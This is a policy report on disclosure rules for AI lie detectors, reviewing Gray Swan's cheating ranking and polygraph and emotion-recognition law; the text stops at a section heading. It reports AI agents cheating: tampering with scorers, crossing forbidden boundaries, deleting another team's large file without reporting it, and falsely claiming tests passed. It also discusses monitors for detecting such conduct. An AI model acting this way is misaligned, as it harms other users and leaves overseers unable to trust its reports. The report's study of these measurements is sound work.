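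A hospital can't use such a figure without knowing what it measures. If the rate is per summary, fewer than 54 of the 5.4 million summaries contained a severe hallucination. If it is per statement, and a summary contains 40 statements, up to 2,160 summaries, or one in 2,500, could have contained one. The hospital also needs to know who decides that an error is "severe", and whether the count includes errors that a reviewer corrected before a doctor saw them. Under any definition, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would require checking about 300,000 independent cases and finding no severe error.

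The Texas Attorney General and Pieces, a health care AI company, settled in September 2024. Pieces's main duty is to clearly disclose the definition of any metric it advertises, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. State AG Report says Pieces must also explain how it calculates the metric and disclose known risks of error, and may not misrepresent its products' accuracy. Pieces may have an independent auditor substantiate a metric instead of explaining it. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* adds that Pieces must ensure hospital staff know how much to rely on its products.

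Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024), but the settlement imposed none. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement lasts five years, but the state may rescind it after one.

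Paxton obtained these duties without having to prove the true rate. That makes the approach attractive for lie detectors, whose true error rates are even harder to establish. But the settlement lets a seller either explain a figure or have it audited, and a seller could define sensitivity perfectly yet measure it on faulty data. For a claim as strong as "detects lies", a regulator should require both the definition and a test by an outsider.

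### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 adds that the instructions must describe the system's purpose, the accuracy a user can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The company that uses the system must follow the instructions.

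The duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the dates as amended in 2026. The rules will cover the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Articles 13 and 15 don't prescribe a metric, so for now a provider could declare an AUROC and leave out the false positive rate at the threshold customers use.

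A stand-alone lie detector for AI may fall outside both groups. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and recognising people's emotions, but checking whether a chatbot lied is not among them. The list does include safety components of critical infrastructure, which might cover a detector that watches an AI agent running part of a power grid. However, the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Quality control unrelated to safety doesn't count. A seller could therefore avoid coverage by marketing the detector as a quality monitor for AI output rather than as protection for the grid.

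A detector can also come under the Act indirectly. If a recruitment company builds one into its high-risk product, it must declare the accuracy of the whole product, and Article 25 requires a written agreement under which its suppliers provide the information it needs. But a bank that buys the same detector for its customer-service chatbot has no such right to information.

### Nine things to disclose

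A regulator could require a short public sheet for any product that a company advertises as detecting lies or deception by AI. It should cover nine things:

1. What the product detects, with the kinds of deception it doesn't cover. Otherwise a buyer will assume that "deception" includes slanted reports and hidden aims.
2. The definition of every metric, including what one case is (a statement, an answer, a session or a model) and what the percentage is a share of.
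3. The test data, who made them, how the testers knew that the lies were lies, and how many times the seller attempted the test. A score means little on data that the seller wrote or had already practised on.
4. The subject models and their versions, because a detector that works on one release may fail on the next.
5. The threshold, with the sensitivity and false positive rate at that threshold and a margin of error for each. These are the numbers a buyer needs to predict false alarms and misses.
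6. Known failures, including the worst result for any kind of lie or any model. An average can hide a detector that misses one kind completely.
7. The access the product needs to the subject model, and the access the testers had. A buyer who can't obtain the model's internal states can't use a probe that reads them.
8. Who paid for the tests, and what other business the tester has with the seller.
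9. The date on which the results expire, and the events that end them sooner.

Evaluators already accept some of these duties for their own work. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on evaluators working inside AI companies to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Funding disclosures can be quite specific. In its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the non-profit Transluce reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees.

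Sellers may object that a list of known failures helps competitors, or anyone who wants to evade the detector. The public sheet can name the kind of failure ("misses most lies in long sessions") and leave the examples to a confidential annex for buyers and regulators. Sellers should still have to disclose that the failure exists, since customers would otherwise rely on the product where it doesn't work.

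The following sheet is for Plumbline 2.1, an invented detector for two invented models.

| Plumbline 2.1 | Disclosure sheet, 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detects | False reports by an AI agent about its own work, such as "all tests passed", when the session log shows that it had the correct information |
| Does not cover | Omissions, slanted summaries, role-play, honest mistakes, hidden aims |
| Subject models | Corvid 30B and Corvid 70B, release 4.1 only |
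| Unit of measurement | One report by the agent. Sensitivity is the share of lying reports flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of honest reports flagged |
| Test data | 400 lies and 3,000 honest reports, written by an outside laboratory and never shown to the seller. Session logs establish what the agent knew |
| Attempts | Two. Version 2.0 failed to meet the seller's target in June |
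| Threshold | 0.71, fixed before the test and set by default in the product |
| Lies told on instruction | 180 of 200 caught: 90% (95% interval 85% to 93%) |
| Lies by models trained to lie | 132 of 200 caught: 66%. The lies came from eight models, and the share caught ranged from 24% to 92%. Eight models are too few for a reliable margin of error |
| Honest reports flagged | 24 of 3,000: 0.8% (95% interval 0.5% to 1.2%) |
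| Meaning of an alarm | At the 66% rate, about 45% of alarms are real if one report in 100 is a lie, and about 8% if one in 1,000 is |
| Known failures | Missed 19 of 25 lies by one test model. Not tested in languages other than English |
| Access needed | The model's internal states while it writes. The testers had the same |
| Who paid | The seller, a fixed fee in advance. The laboratory has no other business with it |
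| Expires | 10 May 2027, or when the developer retrains the model or the seller changes the detector |

The seller could use the same results to truthfully advertise Plumbline as "99% accurate" for a customer whose agent lies in one report in 1,000, since nearly all of that agent's reports are honest. The sheet is less flattering, but it shows the customer why to check alarms before acting on them. It also shows an auditor why not to use Plumbline to clear a model, since Plumbline missed three-quarters of the lies by one of the eight models trained to lie.

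### Reading the Gray Swan ranking

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public ranking that makes a good test of the list. It covers 17 sets of safety tests, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Among 20 models, the rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Although Gray Swan is rating models rather than selling a lie detector, a company choosing an agent would use the ranking much as it would use a detector's verdict.

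A buyer needs to know what Gray Swan counts as cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a forbidden boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report. That is bad behaviour, but the agent could have done this without making a false statement, so a buyer would be wrong to read the table as a ranking of honesty.

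A cheating rate also depends on what it is divided by. The tracker defines its rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Other studies use a different denominator, which can more than double the figure. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. They passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating therefore accounted for 15.4% of all runs (41.5 minus 26.1) or 37.1% of successful ones (15.4 divided by 41.5). Instructions also changed the results. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened the models with automatic failure, his measure of the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. A customer whose instructions differ from the tester's shouldn't expect the same rate.

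Small differences in the ranking mean little. Faisal reports that Gray Swan set the 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times. At 125 runs per model, GPT-6.2 Astra would have cheated once, and one more cheat would have doubled its rate. The number of runs must have varied, though, because no whole number of cheats in 125 runs gives the reported rates of 4.1% or 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. On this evidence, a buyer can confidently prefer it to Gemini 3.8 Flash but can hardly distinguish it from Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0%. Results from the same environment may also not be independent.

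A person or a tool also has to judge whether each run was a cheat, and that judgment has its own error rates. Two government bodies explain well how they made this judgment. UK AISI, the British institute that tested lie detectors on 31 models, used an AI monitor to find cheating in its own evaluations. It checked the monitor against cheats that people had found and describes the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each cheat it reported and tells readers to treat its figures as detections by its current tool, not as "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". Sellers who publish a ranking should put a similar caveat beside the table.

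Gray Swan discloses a lot. The tracker's front page gives the metric's definition, the number of scenarios and models, and each model's release date. It links to a methodology, an independence policy, an error-reporting form and a change log. Faisal adds that the detailed results are free to download and that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers. On 2 December the log recorded a credit to Meta on the cheating test, so a buyer comparing Meta's models with others should find out what Meta contributed. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models took the first four places. Readers should know this, though it isn't evidence of bias.

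How models rank also depends on which danger is tested. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. A firm whose agents read emails from strangers may care more about resistance to this attack than about cheating.

### Whether buyers use what sellers disclose

Disclosure costs little, since sellers who test their products already have most of the numbers. It also lets customers, who know their own needs, decide which error rates to accept. A bank may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one lie, while a games studio may not, and the regulator doesn't have to set one threshold for both. Disclosure helps even when few customers read it, because rivals and researchers can check the figures, and an authority can act more easily against a precise false statement than a vague one.

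The main objection to requiring disclosure is that buyers ignore it. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked about 48,000 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and reported in 2014 that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. A company that buys an AI monitor has lawyers and security staff, but experts neglect disclosures too. After Pennsylvania began publishing a guide to heart surgeons' death rates, Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed the state's cardiologists in 1996 and found that 82% of respondents knew about the guide, but 87% said it had little or no influence on where they referred patients.

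More worryingly, 63% of the surgeons in the same survey said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, who were more likely to die and worsen their figures. A detector company could avoid hard cases in the same way, by leaving difficult answers unscored or by narrowing the list of lies it covers to the easy ones. The sheet therefore needs to state how many answers were unscored, and a regulator should compare the list of lies covered with the advertisement.

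Disclosure sometimes works by embarrassing sellers, even if buyers hardly react. Judith Hibbard and colleagues found that Wisconsin hospitals whose safety results were published did more to improve than those that received their results privately or not at all. A later study found no significant change in the hospitals' market share. Gray Swan hopes for a similar effect. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes Kolter's hope for a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety.

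The best-known evidence that disclosure works is weaker than it once looked. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that this cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed that better data did not support the estimate. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades began, and illness then fell by similar amounts in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Restaurant grades are also much easier to understand than a false positive rate. Regulators should expect disclosure to influence sellers, auditors and a few careful buyers, but should not count on it to protect everyone else.

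Sellers can also mislead buyers with accurate numbers by running many tests and publishing only the best results. Suppose a detector catches 80% of lies and its seller tests it on 20 different sets of 50 lies. By luck alone, the best of the 20 results will be about 90% on average. Something similar has happened with rankings of AI models. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular public ranking before releasing Llama 4. Sellers should have to register each test before running it and report every result, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

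Sellers can also train on public test data. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote new arithmetic problems to match a popular published set. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, although the leading models showed little sign of it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, and the organisers of the *Aletheia's Quest* contest hid their final data sets. But outsiders can't check hidden questions for faulty labels like those researchers found in Liars' Bench. Hidden questions may also leak if testers run a model on its developer's servers, where the developer could record them. A test body could replace some of its hidden questions each round and publish the retired ones, so that critics can check the labels once sellers can no longer gain from seeing the questions.

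Standard metrics would make the sheets comparable. American lenders have had to state the cost of a loan as an annual percentage rate since the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, so they can't each choose the formula that makes their loans look cheapest. The nearest equivalent for detectors is the share of lies caught when the threshold is set to flag 1% of honest answers, a setting that several research teams already use. Every seller would have to use the same hidden set of honest answers, because a seller with an easier set could lower the threshold and catch more lies. The regulator would also need a separate figure for each kind of lie, because with a single figure sellers would concentrate on the lies that are easiest to catch.

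## How governments limited polygraphs and emotion recognition

Governments restricted how polygraphs and emotion recognition could be used. This went further than disclosure, which leaves customers free to use a detector for whatever they like. Lawmakers and judges gave four main reasons: the tests were inaccurate, people could not freely refuse them, they intruded on private life, and their results could replace the judgement of a jury or an employer. If somebody builds a better device, a limit that rests only on inaccuracy becomes hard to defend, but coercion and privacy would still be reasons to restrict even a perfect one.

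### The 1983 review of polygraph research

In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to let federal agencies use polygraphs to screen staff with access to highly classified information. A House committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, to review the evidence.

A polygraph cannot itself detect deception, according to OTA's *Conclusions*. It records blood pressure, breathing and sweating, and an examiner infers a lie by comparing the reactions to different questions. In criminal cases, examiners usually compared reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to vague "control" questions about past misdeeds, which make nearly everyone uneasy. An innocent person should react more strongly to the control questions. In job screening, examiners typically used neutral questions for comparison instead, a method hardly anyone had studied.

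OTA found ten field studies of criminal investigations that met minimum scientific standards. On average, examiners correctly identified 86.3% of the guilty and 76% of the innocent. They wrongly judged 19.1% of the innocent deceptive, but the rate in individual studies ranged from 0 to 75%. In 14 laboratory simulations, examiners correctly identified only 63.7% of the guilty and 57.9% of the innocent. OTA concluded that the polygraph did better than chance in criminal investigations, but that its error rates could be significant. It declined to give an overall accuracy figure because the results varied so much.

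OTA found very little evidence that polygraphs work for screening. The CIA said it had classified research supporting this use, but OTA did not review it. OTA also calculated what happens when few of the people tested are guilty, and warned that screening would produce many false accusations. This was 20 years before the National Research Council's example of the ten spies. OTA added that penalties for refusing a test could make the results less accurate, because a usable reading depends on the person's cooperation.

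Politicians simplified these findings. In the House debate of November 1987 (Congressional Record, *Employee Polygraph Protection Act*, 1987), Representative Alan Wheat said OTA's studies indicated that the tests were "no better than 85 percent reliable", although OTA had said that no single figure was possible.

### State bans and how employers avoided them

By then employers were giving about two million polygraph tests a year. Some questions had nothing to do with the job. Cullen (1990), in *The Specific Incident Exemption of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act*, reports that the Coors brewery asked employees whether they were communists and how much they owed on their homes.

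States regulated polygraphs before Congress did, starting with Massachusetts in 1959. *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), from the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources, describes how widely their laws varied at the time. Twelve states and the District of Columbia barred most private employers from requiring or requesting a test as a condition of employment. Another ten let employers request a test but not require one, which gave little protection to an applicant who needed the job. Nine states had no law on the subject, and the rest regulated the tests or the examiners.

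Employers could get around a state's ban by crossing a state line. The Senate committee heard from a man who had applied for a sales job in Maryland, where employers could not require a polygraph test. When he declined to take one, the company told him it would assign him to a store in Virginia, where he would have to. He then took the test in Maryland with a Virginia examiner. The company told the same hearing that it had never been found to violate Maryland's law. The committee concluded that states often failed to enforce their bans and that many victims did not know their rights.

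### The Employee Polygraph Protection Act, clause by clause

The U.S. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, which took effect that December, defines a lie detector as a polygraph, voice stress analyser or similar mechanical or electrical device used to give a "diagnostic opinion" about a person's honesty. The Senate committee wanted the definition to cover devices that sellers might later market as lie detectors. Because the definition depends on use, a heart monitor in a clinic is not a lie detector, but it could become one if an employer used its readings to judge an applicant's honesty.

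The Employee Polygraph Protection Act's definition of a lie detector does not cover written honesty tests. The committee's reason was that it had received few complaints about them. Senator Dan Quayle found this odd, since the committee might have received plenty if it had looked. Employers soon became interested in these tests and in pre-recorded telephone interviews as substitutes for the polygraph, according to *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (Cross, 1989).

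Under the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, private employers may not require, request or suggest a lie detector test. They may not use or ask about the results of a test given by someone else, or punish anyone for refusing a test, failing one or complaining under the Act. An employee cannot sign these rights away, except to settle a claim. Congress banned requests as well as requirements, which closed a gap in the laws of ten states.

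**The exemptions.** The Act leaves five main groups free to test:

- Federal, state and local governments may test their own staff.
- The federal government may test certain contractors in intelligence and counterintelligence work.
- Security companies may test applicants for jobs such as guarding power plants, water supplies or cash.
- Companies that make or distribute controlled drugs may test applicants who would have direct access to them, and current staff during an investigation.
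- Any other private employer may ask an employee to take a test during an investigation of a specific loss, such as a theft. The employee must have had access to the property, and the employer must have a reasonable suspicion and explain it in writing before the test.

These exemptions allow private employers to use only a polygraph. A voice stress analyser remains illegal for them even in a theft investigation, because Congress had seen some evidence for the polygraph in that setting and none for the alternatives.

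When the Act permits a test, the employee must receive written notice and be able to see every question beforehand, and may consult a lawyer or employee representative. The examiner may not ask about religion, race, politics, sex or trade unions, and the employee may stop at any time. A test must last at least 90 minutes, and an examiner may give no more than five a day. The minimum length excluded the quick screening tests then common in workplaces. F. Lee Bailey, a prominent advocate of the polygraph, had told the Senate committee that a 15-minute test did not deserve to be called a polygraph test. The Act also sets qualifications for private examiners and forbids them to recommend whether to employ the person.

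Before acting against an employee based on a polygraph result, an employer must interview them about it and give them the examiner's conclusion, the questions and the charts. In a theft investigation, the employer also needs "additional supporting evidence". Admissions during the test count as such evidence, and the evidence that justified the test can too. An employer with a reasonable suspicion can therefore dismiss someone after a failed test without finding anything new.

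The rule for security and drug companies is even weaker, because it only bars them from using a result as the "sole basis" for a decision. Cullen imagines a nuclear plant that rejects an applicant for a guard job because he failed a polygraph test, but doesn't tell him why. If he sued, the plant could point to his education or experience, and he would probably lose.

**Penalties.** The Secretary of Labor can impose a civil penalty, which the Act set at up to $10,000, and can seek a court order to stop violations. Employees and applicants can sue within three years for a job, a promotion or lost wages. Companies that sell lie detectors face no penalty, because the Act regulates only employers.

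The usual estimate is that the Act ended 85% of tests. In the Senate committee's data, 70% of all tests screened job applicants and another 15% were random tests of current staff, and Congress banned most of both. Cullen wrote that about 85% of private employers' tests "should be eliminated", and Cross used the same figure a year after the Act passed. Neither counted tests before and after the Act. The actual drop may have been smaller, because security and drug companies could still screen some applicants, or larger, because the paperwork gave employers a reason to abandon tests that remained legal.

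### Employers' objections and the exemption for government

Employers said Congress was taking away a useful tool against a serious problem. Cullen cites estimates that employee theft cost between $9.2 billion and $50 billion a year. Representative George Darden told the House that theft raised retail prices by 10% to 15% and dishonest employees took more than ten times as much from banks as robbers did. He proposed minimum federal standards for polygraph tests instead of a ban. Companies also said they used the results as one part of a larger investigation, according to the chairman's opening statement in the House Committee on Education and Labor's *Polygraph Testing in the Private Work Force* (1987).

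The Senate committee found it plausible, as employers argued, that the threat of a test could deter theft and that a test could help an innocent employee answer an accusation. It replied that the exemption for investigations preserved both benefits. It had also seen no evidence that employees stole more in states with total bans. Nobody appears to have given the committee a careful comparison, so this does not show that the bans did no harm. But several large users of polygraphs, including the national associations of bankers, restaurants and convenience stores, supported the Senate's bill after opposing the broader ban in the House. The American Polygraph Association (1988) attributed the Act to lobbying by trade unions and called its wording extremely confusing.

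Opponents also objected to the bill's double standard. Quayle said he did not believe the polygraph was valid, but he opposed the bill, partly because it imposed federal rules on hiring. He asked why the same device, used by the same examiner, should be reliable for some defence contractors and unreliable for drug wholesalers. Congress later added an exemption for drug wholesalers.

The committee's main reasons for exempting government had little to do with accuracy. The US Constitution gives public employees some protection from intrusions by their employer that private employees lack. The Texas Supreme Court had recently ruled that a state agency's polygraph tests violated its employees' privacy. For contractors, the committee cited national security and the Defense Department's strict rules, under which nobody could lose their job for refusing or failing a test. Cullen also gives a procedural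 reason from the final negotiations, which was that the committees that wrote the Act had no jurisdiction over intelligence agencies.

These reasons explain the exemption, but the exemption left government free to screen staff with polygraphs, the use for which OTA had found the least evidence. The Defense Department's safeguards did not apply everywhere. OTA reported that an applicant to the National Security Agency (NSA) who refused a test could lose the chance of a job.

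The agencies' best defence of the polygraph was that it made people talk, whatever its accuracy. The NSA told OTA that the most important results were what people disclosed before and after the readings. The method relied on fear, and the Senate report quotes an examiner who called the polygraph "the best confession-getter since the cattle-prod".

Fear of the polygraph did not deter Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed CIA polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 and kept his access to secrets until his arrest in 1994. The Soviet authorities executed at least ten of the agents he betrayed. One case can't establish an error rate, and the CIA missed other signs, such as his unexplained wealth. But missing this one spy did great harm, and the government had kept the polygraph largely to catch spies like him.

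### Polygraphs in court and on probation

Courts have mostly excluded polygraph evidence, but not always for the same reason. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected evidence from an early lie detector based on blood pressure because the technique had not gained general acceptance among physiologists and psychologists. Under the same standard, a technique could become admissible if those experts later came to accept it.

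The US Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998). Edward Scheffer, an airman accused of using drugs, wanted to tell the court that he had passed a polygraph test. Eight of the nine justices upheld the ban because experts still disagreed about the polygraph's reliability. Four of them added that deciding who is telling the truth is the jury's job. The other four did not accept that argument, and they said the government's case was inconsistent with its heavy use of polygraphs for security decisions.

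Canada's Supreme Court excluded polygraph evidence for reasons that do not depend on accuracy. In *R. v. Béland* (1987), two men accused of conspiring to commit robbery offered to take polygraph tests to support their testimony. The court ruled the results inadmissible because they would break existing rules against bolstering a witness's credibility, and because a judge or jury needs no expert to decide whom to believe. Justice William McIntyre wrote that even a significant error rate would not be enough on its own to exclude the polygraph. The Canadian rule would therefore exclude even a far more accurate machine, which the rule in *Frye* might admit.

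Neither approach limits how police use polygraphs before trial. In *R. v. Oickle* (2000), the Supreme Court of Canada admitted a confession that police had obtained after telling a suspect he had failed a polygraph test. The result was not used as evidence of guilt, but it had helped police obtain the confession.

In England and Wales, the government openly uses polygraphs to put pressure on offenders. Probation officers can require some sex offenders to take tests as a condition of release from prison, and in 2021 Parliament extended the power to terrorist offenders. Under the Offender Management Act 2007, prosecutors may not use an offender's answers or physical reactions during a test as evidence in a criminal trial. Offenders cannot be sent back to prison just for failing a test, but they can be for refusing one or for making an admission that reveals a breach of their release conditions.

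In an evaluation of the pilot scheme, Theresa Gannon and colleagues found that offenders who faced polygraph tests disclosed more information relevant to their risk than a comparison group. This supports using the tests to obtain disclosures, but not to identify lies. The scheme allows a degree of coercion that Congress rejected for job applicants. The argument for this is that the offenders have committed serious crimes and would otherwise still be in prison.

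### What faces reveal and what the EU banned

Emotion recognition software infers a feeling from a facial movement, which is much like the inference a polygraph examiner makes. Concluding from that feeling that the person is lying requires a second inference.

In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published a review of more than 1,000 studies, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They asked how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion, whether they make it only then, and whether the pattern holds across situations and cultures. On average, people scowled only about 30% of the time when they were angry, and they also scowled for other reasons, such as concentration. Software that treated every scowl as anger would therefore miss most anger and raise many false alarms.

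Other researchers think faces reveal more than this. Alan Cowen and colleagues used machine learning to examine six million videos from 144 countries, and reported in 2021 that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world. That is good evidence of a pattern across millions of people, but an employer needs a reliable reading of one person at one moment, which is harder to obtain.

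Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, even if those people consent. The Act's preamble lists the main shortcomings of emotion recognition as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which closely match the questions in Barrett's review. As a separate reason, it cites the intrusiveness of the technology and the fact that workers and students have less power than their employers and schools. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

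The only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission interprets safety as protecting life and health, not protecting property against theft or fraud. Congress let American employers keep the polygraph mainly to prevent theft, so the two laws differ most on the use that employers valued most. The guidelines also apply the ban to job applicants, including in video interviews.

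The ban has several gaps. It covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as the face or voice, so it doesn't apply to software that infers mood from the words of an email. A call centre may track its customers' anger but not its employees'. It is also unclear how far the ban applies to lie detection. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers "emotions or intentions", but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, and the preamble's examples don't include deceit. A tool that infers fear and then reports a lie is probably banned at work, but a seller could argue that the ban doesn't cover a tool that calculates a deception score directly from the voice.

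The Act gives police and border authorities more freedom. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to ban emotion recognition in policing and border control as well, but the final Act did not include that ban. It classes AI systems that these authorities use "as polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk, which means they are legal if other law permits them but must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The EU had already given about €4.5 million to iBorderCtrl, a research project testing software that questioned travellers through an animated border guard and looked for signs of lying in their faces.

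These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027, as will the Act's disclosure duties for other sensitive uses. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that some systems already on the market by then will get a further grace period. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* says the same date applies to emotion recognition that is high-risk but not banned. The date of the workplace ban did not change. Like Congress in 1988, the EU protected people from their employers first and left the state freer to use the same kind of technology.

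### HireVue and the Massachusetts lie detector law

HireVue, an American company, sells software that records job applicants on video as they answer set questions and can score them for the employer. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the FTC that HireVue's scoring was unfair and deceptive. It alleged that the company analysed applicants' faces while denying that it used facial recognition, and that applicants could not find out how the software had scored them.

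By January 2021, the FTC had not announced a case. That month, HireVue said it had stopped including facial analysis in new assessments in 2020. The company continued to score what applicants said, and explained that its analysis of language had improved so much that facial analysis no longer added significant value. Public criticism had also made facial analysis harder to defend.

That same month Brendan Baker applied for a supply chain job at the pharmacy company CVS in Massachusetts and took a HireVue interview. He did not get the job and later sued CVS under the state's lie detector law. That law defines a lie detector more broadly than federal law does, covering any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" whose purpose is to help detect deception, verify truthfulness or assess a person's honesty. It also requires every job application to carry a notice that lie detector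 tests are illegal. According to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024), the notice requirement dates from 1986, and nobody tried to enforce it until April 2023.

Some of the most useful evidence came from HireVue's own marketing. Baker's *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) quotes a company blog post saying that video interviews could help employers "scale your lie detection" and "screen out embellishers". It lists possible interview questions, such as whether the applicant would report a colleague for falsifying records. It also cites a HireVue web page describing a conscientious employee as having "an innate sense of integrity and honor", and a patent listing honesty among the qualities an interview might assess.

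The evidence about facial analysis was weaker. The complaint alleges that HireVue sent videos to Affectiva, whose software labels facial movements and infers emotions from them. But it also quotes an article saying that HireVue had used facial expressions "up until recently", and HireVue's announcement leaves it unclear whether any software analysed Baker's face. The statements about honesty did not depend on whether his face was analysed.

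CVS asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Baker had suffered no real harm and that applicants could not sue over a missing notice. Judge Patti Saris of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts rejected both arguments in *Baker v. CVS Health Corp* (2024). ArentFox Schiff's *Using New Technology to Vet Job Applicants* quotes her reasoning that the notice "would have primed him to view the interview more critically". She did not decide whether the interview was a lie detector test, because CVS's motion did not raise that question. CVS and Baker reached a tentative settlement in July 2024. The *Notice of Tentative Settlement* describes it as an individual settlement, although Baker had also sued on behalf of other applicants.

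A later case made such claims harder to win. Mozart Saint Cyr sued the bank JPMorgan Chase over its use of HireVue, and in October 2025 another federal judge in Massachusetts, Brian Murphy, dismissed his lie detector claim. Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal Lie Detection?* explains that Saint Cyr had not alleged facts suggesting that JPMorgan used the tool to assess honesty, and the judge held that the tool's ability to do so was not enough. The judge sent the separate claim about the missing notice to a state court.

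State courts may not be much more receptive to these claims. New England Biz Law Update (2025) reports that a state judge dismissed claims over the missing notice in a group of cases where the employers used no lie detector tests, and required applicants to show real harm. Applicants have continued to sue, and HR Dive describes a similar claim against Amazon.

Because the law depends on purpose, a seller's words can bring a product within the ban. That is fair to buyers and applicants, since a company that advertises lie detection should expect lie detector laws to apply. But the same rule makes the ban easy to avoid. Fisher Phillips advises employers to avoid suppliers that promise "deception detection" or "honesty scoring", and to ask existing suppliers to change such language. A supplier could delete the phrase but keep the same software and score, leaving applicants no better off.

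The EU's high-risk rules have the same weakness, as the example of a detector marketed as a quality monitor showed. Under draft guidance described by Paul Weiss, providers of general-purpose systems would need to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their marketing, contracts and technical documents to avoid the stricter duties. Requiring consistency helps, because a provider can't disclaim a use in its contract and promote it in a brochure. An authority would still need to look at how customers use the product.

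### The grounds and gaps of each measure

| Measure | Main grounds | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| US state bans on employers' tests, from 1959 | Inaccuracy, coercion, privacy | Some states allowed "requests", and employers moved tests across state lines |
| Employee Polygraph Protection Act, 1988 | Inaccuracy of screening, coercion, privacy | Government and some industries exempt, written tests not covered, and the suspicion behind a test can also support a dismissal |
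| *Frye* (1923) and *Scheffer* (1998) | Inaccuracy, and for four justices in *Scheffer* displaced judgement | Apply only to evidence in court, and could weaken if experts came to accept a device |
| *Béland* (1987) | Displaced judgement | Police may still use a test to obtain a confession |
| Limits on tests of released offenders in England and Wales | Coercion, displaced judgement | Refusing a test or admitting a breach can return the offender to prison |
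| EU ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, 2025 | Inaccuracy, coercion, privacy | Does not cover text, customers, police or borders, and its reach over direct deception scores is unclear |
| EU high-risk rules for polygraph-like tools | Inaccuracy, coercion | Permit the tools, and do not apply until December 2027 |
| Massachusetts lie detector law, as applied to AI interviews | Coercion, privacy | Depends on the purpose of the test, so a seller may escape by changing its marketing |

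## Which limits on use suit tests of AI systems

Laws on polygraphs and emotion recognition mainly protect the person who takes the test. They rest on four grounds: coercion, privacy, inaccuracy and displaced judgement. The first two largely disappear when the subject is an AI model. The other two remain, and how much they matter depends on how people use the result.

### The four grounds when the subject is a model

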